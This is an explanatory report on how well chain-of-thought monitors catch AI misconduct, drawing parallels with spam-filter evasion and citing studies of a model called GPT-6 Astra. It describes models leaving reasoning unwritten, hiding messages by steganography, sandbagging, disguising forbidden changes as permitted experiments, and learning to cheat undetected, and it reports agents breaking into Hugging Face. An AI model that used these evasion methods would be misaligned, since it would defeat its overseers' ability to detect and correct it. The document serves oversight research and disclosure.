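Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing its dangerous abilities, so a model that hid those abilities could end up with weaker safeguards than it needs.

In the decoy test, telling Astra about the monitor was enough to make it write less. Some of its successful attacks had no written reasoning. But the same kind of warning didn't noticeably reduce detection when Astra answered the questions about dangerous knowledge. There, detection fell only when OpenAI explicitly told Astra to evade the monitor.

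GPT-6 Astra could also lower its monitorability on request, but couldn't raise it. A model might therefore be easy to read during a test and harder afterwards. However, Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra in which those with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection on some tests, so controllability alone doesn't show whether a model can evade a monitor.

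Showing a monitor a model's chain of thought doesn't always help it catch violations. In a simulation that Exame describes, AISI used a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's tests in 2025 found the opposite. The AISI result doesn't overturn those findings, because the number of cases and the reason detection fell are unknown. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. A plausible excuse in the reasoning might also mislead a monitor, as happened in one of OpenAI's sabotage tests when Astra presented a forbidden change as a permitted experiment.

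### Computation without written reasoning

The chain of thought is most useful to a monitor when a model can't do the task without it. AISI tested Astra on mathematics problems that it had to answer immediately, and estimated how long a human would need for problems that the model solves 50% of the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra, about 8.6 times the 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had little time for its tests and notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high.

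Astra's design may be part of the explanation. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that part of the model uses recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer. Such a model passes information through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything. It can therefore complete more steps in a row without writing them in the chain of thought, which weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to go through the text. The method is attractive because it can achieve the same performance with less computation.

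Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the method to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder even without such changes. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying its design and taking it further.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. The architecture may still have increased what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's later study of monitorability across a model's life cycle found that certain design changes and better pretraining each had this effect. The published evidence doesn't show how much either contributed to Astra's improvement.

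Astra's written reasoning has also become more compressed. AISI could generally understand it but found more unclear phrases, some of which would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. This looks more like shorthand than a secret code. A more immediate obstacle for outsiders is that they usually see only summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing in AISI's tests of long cyberattack simulations.

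### Evidence on steganographic reasoning

Current models can hide information in innocent-looking text. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both leaked the same confidential figures. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed them with steganography, while Astra mostly used encoded text that looked out of place and was easier for the monitor to notice. OpenAI attributes the difference to Astra being worse at hiding the figures, and saw no sign that it was less willing to hide them. The models already had the figures, so the test involved hiding a message rather than hiding reasoning.

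To look for steganographic reasoning, OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult maths problems secretly while it worked on software. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read everything always noticed. The monitor knew to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made its job easier than in normal use. Even so, if Astra could disguise its reasoning, the monitor should have found nothing obvious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning in Astra, and that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

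Three studies from 2026 examined whether models can be made to conceal their reasoning. *NEST* (Karpov, February) found that leading models could hide a message they already had but couldn't usefully reason in hidden form. Schulz and colleagues (September) found that models learned to hide messages or reason in an obvious code much more easily than they learned steganographic reasoning, except when the visible task made hiding unusually convenient. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, November) found that models with more control over their reasoning could reveal less by leaving things out, although tasks that needed written reasoning stayed easier to monitor.

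These results agree with what OpenAI saw in Astra. Steganographic reasoning is probably harder than omission because the model has to get each hidden step right while keeping the visible text sensible, whereas omission only requires it to write less. The exception that Schulz and colleagues found shows that steganographic reasoning is still possible. Omission is the more immediate problem, and it will grow if models continue to need less written reasoning for difficult tasks.

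## Which lessons from filter evasion apply to AI monitors

Spam filters improved when their developers learned to restore disguised words, treat the disguise as evidence, and check things that spammers find hard to change. AI developers are using or testing a counterpart to each defence. Checks on a model's actions have carried over best. Decoding its text has been less useful, because GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors mainly by leaving things out.

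| Defence against spam and code words | Counterpart for AI models | Measured effect on AI models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Paraphrasing the chain of thought | A specially trained paraphraser exposed nearly all of a private code in a small test | Cannot restore what the model never wrote |
| Treating disguise as a sign of spam | Flagging illegible reasoning | A monitor noticed Astra's encoded leaks more easily than its predecessor's innocent-looking ones | Honest reasoning can look strange too |
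| Checks on senders, links and payments | Checks on actions and permissions | Monitors that saw Astra's actions caught all or nearly all of its attacks and sabotage | A deliberate wrong answer involves no suspicious action |
| Making it costly for spammers to test a filter | Keeping monitors out of the reward | When OpenAI did the opposite, a model kept cheating and the monitor caught almost none of it | Other kinds of training can still change the reasoning |
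| Classifiers that read context | Capable monitors that see reasoning and actions | Usually better than either alone, but in one simulation the reasoning raised missed violations from 19% to 51% | A plausible excuse can mislead the monitor |

### Paraphrasing a model's reasoning

Normalisation works on spam because a program can usually identify the word the spammer meant. Paraphrasing applies a similar idea to a chain of thought. A second model rewords the reasoning before the first model continues from it. The rewording may destroy a hidden message that depended on the exact wording.

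Researchers also test a model by paraphrasing its reasoning, keeping the apparent meaning the same, and checking whether the model still does the task as well. A drop in performance suggests that the exact words helped the model in a way an ordinary reader could not see. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers report tests like this.

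Anthropic uses a longer version to look for codes that a model may have learned during reinforcement learning. According to Anwar and colleagues' paper on steganography, Anthropic paraphrases the trained model's reasoning, then trains one copy of the original base model on the unaltered text and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the unaltered text performs better, that text may contain encoded reasoning.

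The comparison can miss a code or suggest one that isn't there. The two models may perform equally well despite a code, either because it survived the paraphrasing or because the base model saw too few examples to learn it. They may also differ when there is no code, for example if the paraphraser dropped a plainly stated step in the argument. The spam tools had a similar problem with words missing from their dictionaries, but a person could spot the mistake by reading the repaired text.

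### What an informed reader gains

The steganographic gap, which Anwar and colleagues proposed in February 2026, avoids some of these problems because it measures how much more a passage helps a receiver who can decode it than a sentinel who cannot. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a score of at most 1. In the first section's example, where the receiver gained 50 points and the sentinel gained 5, the score is 0.9, meaning that the sentinel misses 90% of the receiver's gain. When the text is a chain of thought, the model that wrote it serves as the receiver, so the auditor does not need to know the code.

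To see whether the measure works, Anwar and colleagues trained small models to keep track of a series of coin flips in code words. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. With the four-word model as receiver, they tried two sentinels:

| What the sentinel knew | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Gap on the scale up to 1 |
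|---|---|---|---|
| None of the code words | 52 points | About 4 points | 0.92 |
| "Sun" and "Moon" only | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |

A sentinel with no training in the code could partly work it out by reasoning for longer. When the researchers made it do this with the two-word code, the gap shrank and the sentinel more often wrote that "Sun" meant heads.

They then trained a small model as a paraphraser, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalizing it if its rewriting changed the receiver's answer. This nearly closed the gap, because the paraphraser learned to put the hidden information into words that the sentinel could use. A paraphraser trained only to keep the answers right did not have this effect. Just asking a model to reword reasoning may therefore leave a code in place. However, the test used an easy code with two meanings, and a code for complicated plans would be harder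 to expose.

The gap should be zero if anyone can read the code. Anwar and colleagues tested this with a model that summarised loan applications and then decided them from its own summaries. In its training data, the right decision was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones, but the model lost reward for mentioning nationality. It learned to write negative summaries for the English and positive ones for the Welsh. The original model, without this training, predicted the decisions from those summaries just as well, at about 88%, so there was no positive gap. A gap of zero means that the sentinel can use the text as well as the receiver can, but the text may still be dishonest, as these summaries were in leaving out the real reason for each decision.

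The measure also depends on what the auditor asks. In another test, the researchers disguised the words in some reasoning about maths problems but left the numbers readable. The sentinel could still get the answers from the numbers, so the gap was near zero. But it could no longer find remarks in which the model appeared to realise it was being tested, so the gap for that question was large. An auditor who asked only about the answers would have missed the disguise.

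A message that affects the model's behaviour only much later would also escape detection, and a model acting as the receiver could perform badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several sentinels, or keeping the sentinel secret, so that the model cannot calibrate how badly it performs.

### Strange reasoning as evidence

In Graham's filter, "V1agra" was much stronger evidence of spam than "Viagra", because hardly anyone with honest intentions wrote it that way. Strange reasoning is weaker evidence that a model is hiding something, because training can also produce it. Korbak and colleagues point out that training which rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable, and in earlier experiments such training made models drift away from ordinary English.

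Suppose odd phrases appear in 20% of the transcripts in which a model misbehaves and in 10% of the rest. An odd phrase then only doubles the odds of misbehavior. If the model misbehaves in 1 transcript in 10,000, it misbehaves in about 1 in 5,000 of those with odd phrases. A monitor that flagged all of them would give its reviewers about 5,000 false alarms for each real case.

Illegibility is more useful for spotting a general trend. Davies and Bearman propose scoring each chain of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a language model whose ratings developers have checked against human ratings. A developer could tell from a falling average that monitors are losing the ability to read the model's reasoning, whatever the cause. However, a false justification would still score 4 if it were easy to follow.

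### Checks on actions and permissions

Spammers can reword a message in seconds, but the payments study found that they cannot easily replace a bank. Similarly, an AI model can describe a plan to delete a database in any words, or leave it unstated, but it still has to issue the command. A monitor can read that command, and a permission check can refuse it without reading anything if the model's account has no right to delete the database.

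OpenAI relied heavily on such controls after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened the isolation and network controls around that training. It also encrypts saved versions of Astra. Its monitoring system pages staff who can stop a job, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a flag is false.

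A monitor that responds within half an hour may be fast enough to stop a long sabotage campaign, but an agent can copy a password or delete files in seconds. Preventing harm that quick requires a control that acts before the command runs. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much as running the models it watches, whereas the latest version of Anthropic's chatbot classifiers probably adds less than 1%.

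OpenAI's figures measure speed and cost, not how much harm the controls prevent. The best evidence is still the tests in which monitors that saw Astra's actions caught nearly everything except deliberate underperformance. Permissions are similarly limited, because an agent allowed to edit a program can put a flaw in it without breaking any access rule, just as a spammer can authenticate a domain correctly and then send spam from it.

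Even a good monitor can't catch activity it isn't run on. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if it had been switched on for the agents involved. They add that later attempts to defeat developers' monitoring have found gaps in the activity it covers.

### Keeping the verdict from the model

Spammers can learn what a filter blocks, but it takes effort. Lowd and Meek's attacker had to send tens of thousands of test emails to find the nine words that worked best for getting spam past the filter. A model whose reward includes a monitor's verdict gets feedback on every attempt about whether the monitor caught it. In Baker's experiment, a model trained this way learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

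If the monitor's verdict does not affect the reward, the model has few other ways to learn what the monitor misses. It does not normally remember one task when it starts the next, and nobody tells it which of its actions went unnoticed. But it could read about monitors in its training data, or see a notice in its instructions that someone is watching. In one test, such a notice was enough to make Astra write less.

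Human raters can also put this pressure on a model's reasoning without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues note that if raters can see the reasoning behind an answer, they may favour answers with agreeable reasoning. A reward program trained on their ratings would then reproduce that preference, even if it were never given the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also make no recommendation on whether developers should show users the full reasoning. Users could report problems with it, but developers might then feel pressure to train it to look safe.

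Retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective against padded spam. Part of that lesson applies to AI monitors, since a developer can retrain a monitor on misconduct it missed. Korbak and colleagues suggest training monitors against an agent that is trying to hide what it does. This should be fairly safe if the developer never releases that agent and never uses the results to reward the model it does release.

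### Monitors that read more and reason for longer

Monitors of AI agents, like Anthropic's chatbot filters, tend to do best when they see the whole context. A capable monitor also has an advantage over a simple one because it can take time to work out an unfamiliar code, as the sentinel did with "Sun" and "Moon".

If a much weaker filter must miss something, developers have a reason to use strong models as monitors. But the most advanced model is not always the best reader. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs with a backdoor that a secret input would activate. Other models then tried to recover the secret input from the reasoning. The gap grew as the researchers increased the training from 2,000 to 6,000 examples, but it was smaller with an ordinary GPT-4.1 as the sentinel than with the newer GPT-5.

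Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from one family may share habits that help them read each other, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards hindered it. But AISI warns that related models may share blind spots, which is a reason to choose a monitor from a different family. A developer could use one monitor from the same family and one from another, though running both would cost more.

### Asking questions and reading activations

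These methods all depend on what the model wrote or did, so a monitor has to look elsewhere to recover a thought that is missing from both.

The simplest way is for the monitor to ask the model why it took a suspicious step, then read both the reply and the reasoning behind it. Korbak and colleagues listed this as an idea for future work in 2025. Guan and colleagues later reported that monitors did better when they could ask such questions and read the model's reasoning about them.

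Asking a model to explain its reasoning should help most when it left something out only to be brief. A model that is hiding something can lie, and even an honest one may give the wrong reason. Astra did not become easier to monitor when OpenAI asked it to, so the benefit may be smaller for models like it. Developers would also have to avoid basing rewards on the replies, since this could train the model to invent better excuses.

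A monitor can also read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, as the probe in Anthropic's latest chatbot classifiers does. A spam filter has no comparable access to the spammer's thoughts.

Activations are less certain to expose a model's own hidden plans. Anthropic could train its probe on many known examples of harmful requests and answers, but examples of a model secretly planning sabotage are scarce. Developers mostly have to produce them by telling a model to misbehave, and the resulting activations may differ from those during misbehaviour that nobody asked for. Korbak and colleagues thought in 2025 that turning research on models' internals into reliable monitoring tools would take further breakthroughs. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative to reading the chain of thought.

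### How an AI model differs from a spammer

A spam message only has to carry an advertisement, but a chain of thought may also contain the intermediate steps a model needs to reach its answer. This helps the monitor, because a model that needs those steps has to write something. It also makes rewriting the text riskier, because a bad paraphrase may make the model's answer worse, whereas a spam filter can alter its own copy of an email without changing the one the customer receives.

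A model that needs to write out its reasoning may still use words that don't mean what they seem to mean. Davies and Bearman describe cases in which the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more words, but the words do not reflect what it computes. Researchers can look for this by altering or deleting parts of the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need those parts. If the answer changes, the model used the text, but not necessarily its ordinary meaning.

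A community that uses a code, such as one on Instagram, has to teach it to newcomers or lose them, and moderators can learn it the same way. A model writing to itself has no newcomers to teach, so it doesn't have this constraint. In an experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that inspired the loan test, the model at first relied on the tone of its summaries, which any capable model could read. According to Anwar and colleagues, after much more training it moved to a code that an untrained model could not use as well.

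A model must be able to learn a private code before it can use one. The model in the loan test changed its summaries according to nationality, but it could not work out the nationality from a summary when the researchers asked it to. Korbak and colleagues also note that models learn from ordinary writing first, which gives them a strong tendency to use words in their normal senses. Training can weaken that tendency, but a model does not start with an agreed code, as two friends can.

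Developers also have far more power over their models than an email provider has over spammers. They can run the same task a hundred times, with and without a notice about monitoring, and compare the results. If a model becomes harder to monitor during training, Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier saved version. A fix reaches every copy of the model at once, whereas spammers adapt separately and some never adapt. But the copies also share the same weaknesses, so a way of evading the monitor that works for one will probably work for the others.

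Missing an act of sabotage could do much more harm than missing a spam email, which usually wastes a few seconds of someone's time. A detection rate that is excellent for a spam filter may therefore be too low for an AI monitor. If a widely used model makes 100 independent sabotage attempts and a monitor has a 99% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching them all is about 37%.

Sabotage that takes several steps can be easier to catch. If it takes ten steps and the monitor has a 30% chance of noticing each, the monitor will notice at least one 97% of the time, again assuming the chances are independent. That assumption is doubtful if the model leaves the same thing out at every step, because a monitor that misses the omission once will tend to keep missing it.

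### Disagreement about how much to rely on monitoring

Korbak and colleagues called the chain of thought a fragile opportunity more than a year before Astra's release. They recommended monitoring it alongside other safety methods and warned against a false sense of security, since harmless-looking reasoning proves little on tasks that a model can do without writing. They also thought a developer might reasonably accept some loss of monitorability if a way of supervising the reasoning made models behave much better and only slightly harder to monitor.

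In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini offered AI safety researchers a gloomier precedent than spam. His field studies tiny changes that make a classifier go wrong. In his example, a program correctly identified a photograph of a cat, then labelled an almost identical version "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years and made very limited progress. Carlini broke one defence from a leading security conference by changing one character of the test code, which cut the program's accuracy under attack to 5%.

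Carlini was speaking about image classifiers and jailbreaks, not monitors of reasoning. His attackers can use the classifier's calculations to find the most damaging change, and a model in ordinary use cannot do that to its monitor. Training a model against a monitor is much closer to his case, because it repeatedly pushes the model towards text that the monitor will pass. His warning therefore supports keeping a monitor's judgments out of the training reward.

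He said text might be easier to defend than images, since there are fewer ways to change it, but he thought the defences would be harder to test. He could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and did not think anyone could do that for a language model. He advised choosing a problem that does not require solving his field's problem first. Permission checks fit that advice because they do not need to recognise every disguise.

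OpenAI treats a model's own good behaviour as its main protection against misconduct and monitoring as an additional layer. On this view, a weaker monitor matters less if the model rarely misbehaves. But the two layers are not fully separate, because OpenAI also uses monitors to find out how often its models misbehave. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond its chain of thought.

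Some critics doubt that monitoring written reasoning will remain useful for even another year. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, called the loss of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". OpenAI replied that Astra's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer. It said the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones did, and that this was unintentional.

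Other developers report less dramatic changes. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but its reasoning was still readable and showed no sign of spontaneous obfuscation. It had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro when the chains of thought were equally long. Anthropic found only a slight increase in control from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Mythos 5.1. The companies use different tests, so their figures are hard to compare. But a forecast that monitoring will fail within a year rests largely on the sharp drop in one company's model.

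*Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by someone who worked on AI safety at Meta, describes how classifiers for words and images kept falling behind as people misspelled slurs and changed their code words. Moderators got better results from tracking behaviour, such as how fast and in what pattern people reshared a post. According to the essay, chatbots give monitors much less behaviour to examine because most conversations involve one person and one AI. This is less of a problem with agents that run commands and change files, because they leave a record of what they did.

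*What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) focuses more on how companies organise safety work. Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, argues that AI companies should build safety in from the start, publish failures as well as successes, and share what they learn from incidents. Platforms took years to set up a formal way of sharing information about terrorist content. Her lessons concern harm to users and the public, and they do not show whether a particular monitor will work.

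*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops with 43 experts on subjects such as scams, child safety and extremism. The experts expected generative AI to put attackers ahead at first and then to give defenders better tools. They were discussing people who misuse AI, and the same order may not hold for models that hide their reasoning. Better models make better monitors, but as Astra became more capable, it could also do more without writing anything down.

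### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can rarely check how well a company's filters work, as with Google's figures for Gmail. Davies and Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy want to avoid this with AI monitors. In a proposal that they updated in November 2026, they ask developers to report five indicators, either with each new model or every quarter:

| Indicator | What the developer would provide |
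|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Full reasoning and relevant design details for approved outsiders, who could check whether the model still needs to write its reasoning down |
| Naturalness | The average readability score from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the reasoning matches what the model computed |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor |
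| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone |

The indicators follow a chain of conditions. The reasoning must exist, people must be able to read it, it must reflect what the model is doing, the monitor must catch harm, and the reasoning must reveal something that the actions do not. Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored for usefulness and practicality. They acknowledge that the scores rest partly on their own judgement.

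They let only approved outsiders, such as government bodies and accredited researchers, see the full reasoning, because competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some developers have already given such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a trial risk assessment.

Davies and Bearman also audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three had fully reported uplift and partly reported the other four indicators. They conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one company has reported each. This conclusion is somewhat generous, since partial reports of four indicators do not show that a company would be willing to report them fully. Full access and design details would probably be the hardest to obtain because they are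 the most commercially sensitive.

The proposal lets each company choose its tests. Companies can therefore adopt better tests as researchers develop them, and it is harder to train a model to do well on one particular test. But this freedom also makes companies harder to compare, which is one of the problems Davies and Bearman want disclosure to solve. They recommend that outside evaluators repeat the audit with deeper access, which could make comparison easier if those evaluators ran the same tests on every company's models.

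Disclosure does not oblige anyone to act. OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman think this suggests that concern for reputation may not be enough. They still expect disclosure to help, partly because a company may be more willing to pay for monitorability if it can see its competitors doing so.

Davies and Bearman also describe proposals that focus on how a model is built. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research want developers to report "opaque serial depth", the longest computation that a model can do without writing down a step that people can interpret. A looped model like Astra would score higher if the loops let it do more steps in a row before writing. Because the measure is based on what the design allows, developers could use it to find a problem before any test of behaviour did, but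 a high score would not mean that the model was hiding anything.

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan would require a company that moved away from written reasoning to show that its model had not become harder to monitor. They would preserve designs that keep reasoning readable through company commitments or possibly regulation, and would check training methods for anything that rewards opaque reasoning. A rule about design alone would not have been enough in Astra's case, because OpenAI attributes the model's greater control over its reasoning to something other than its architecture.
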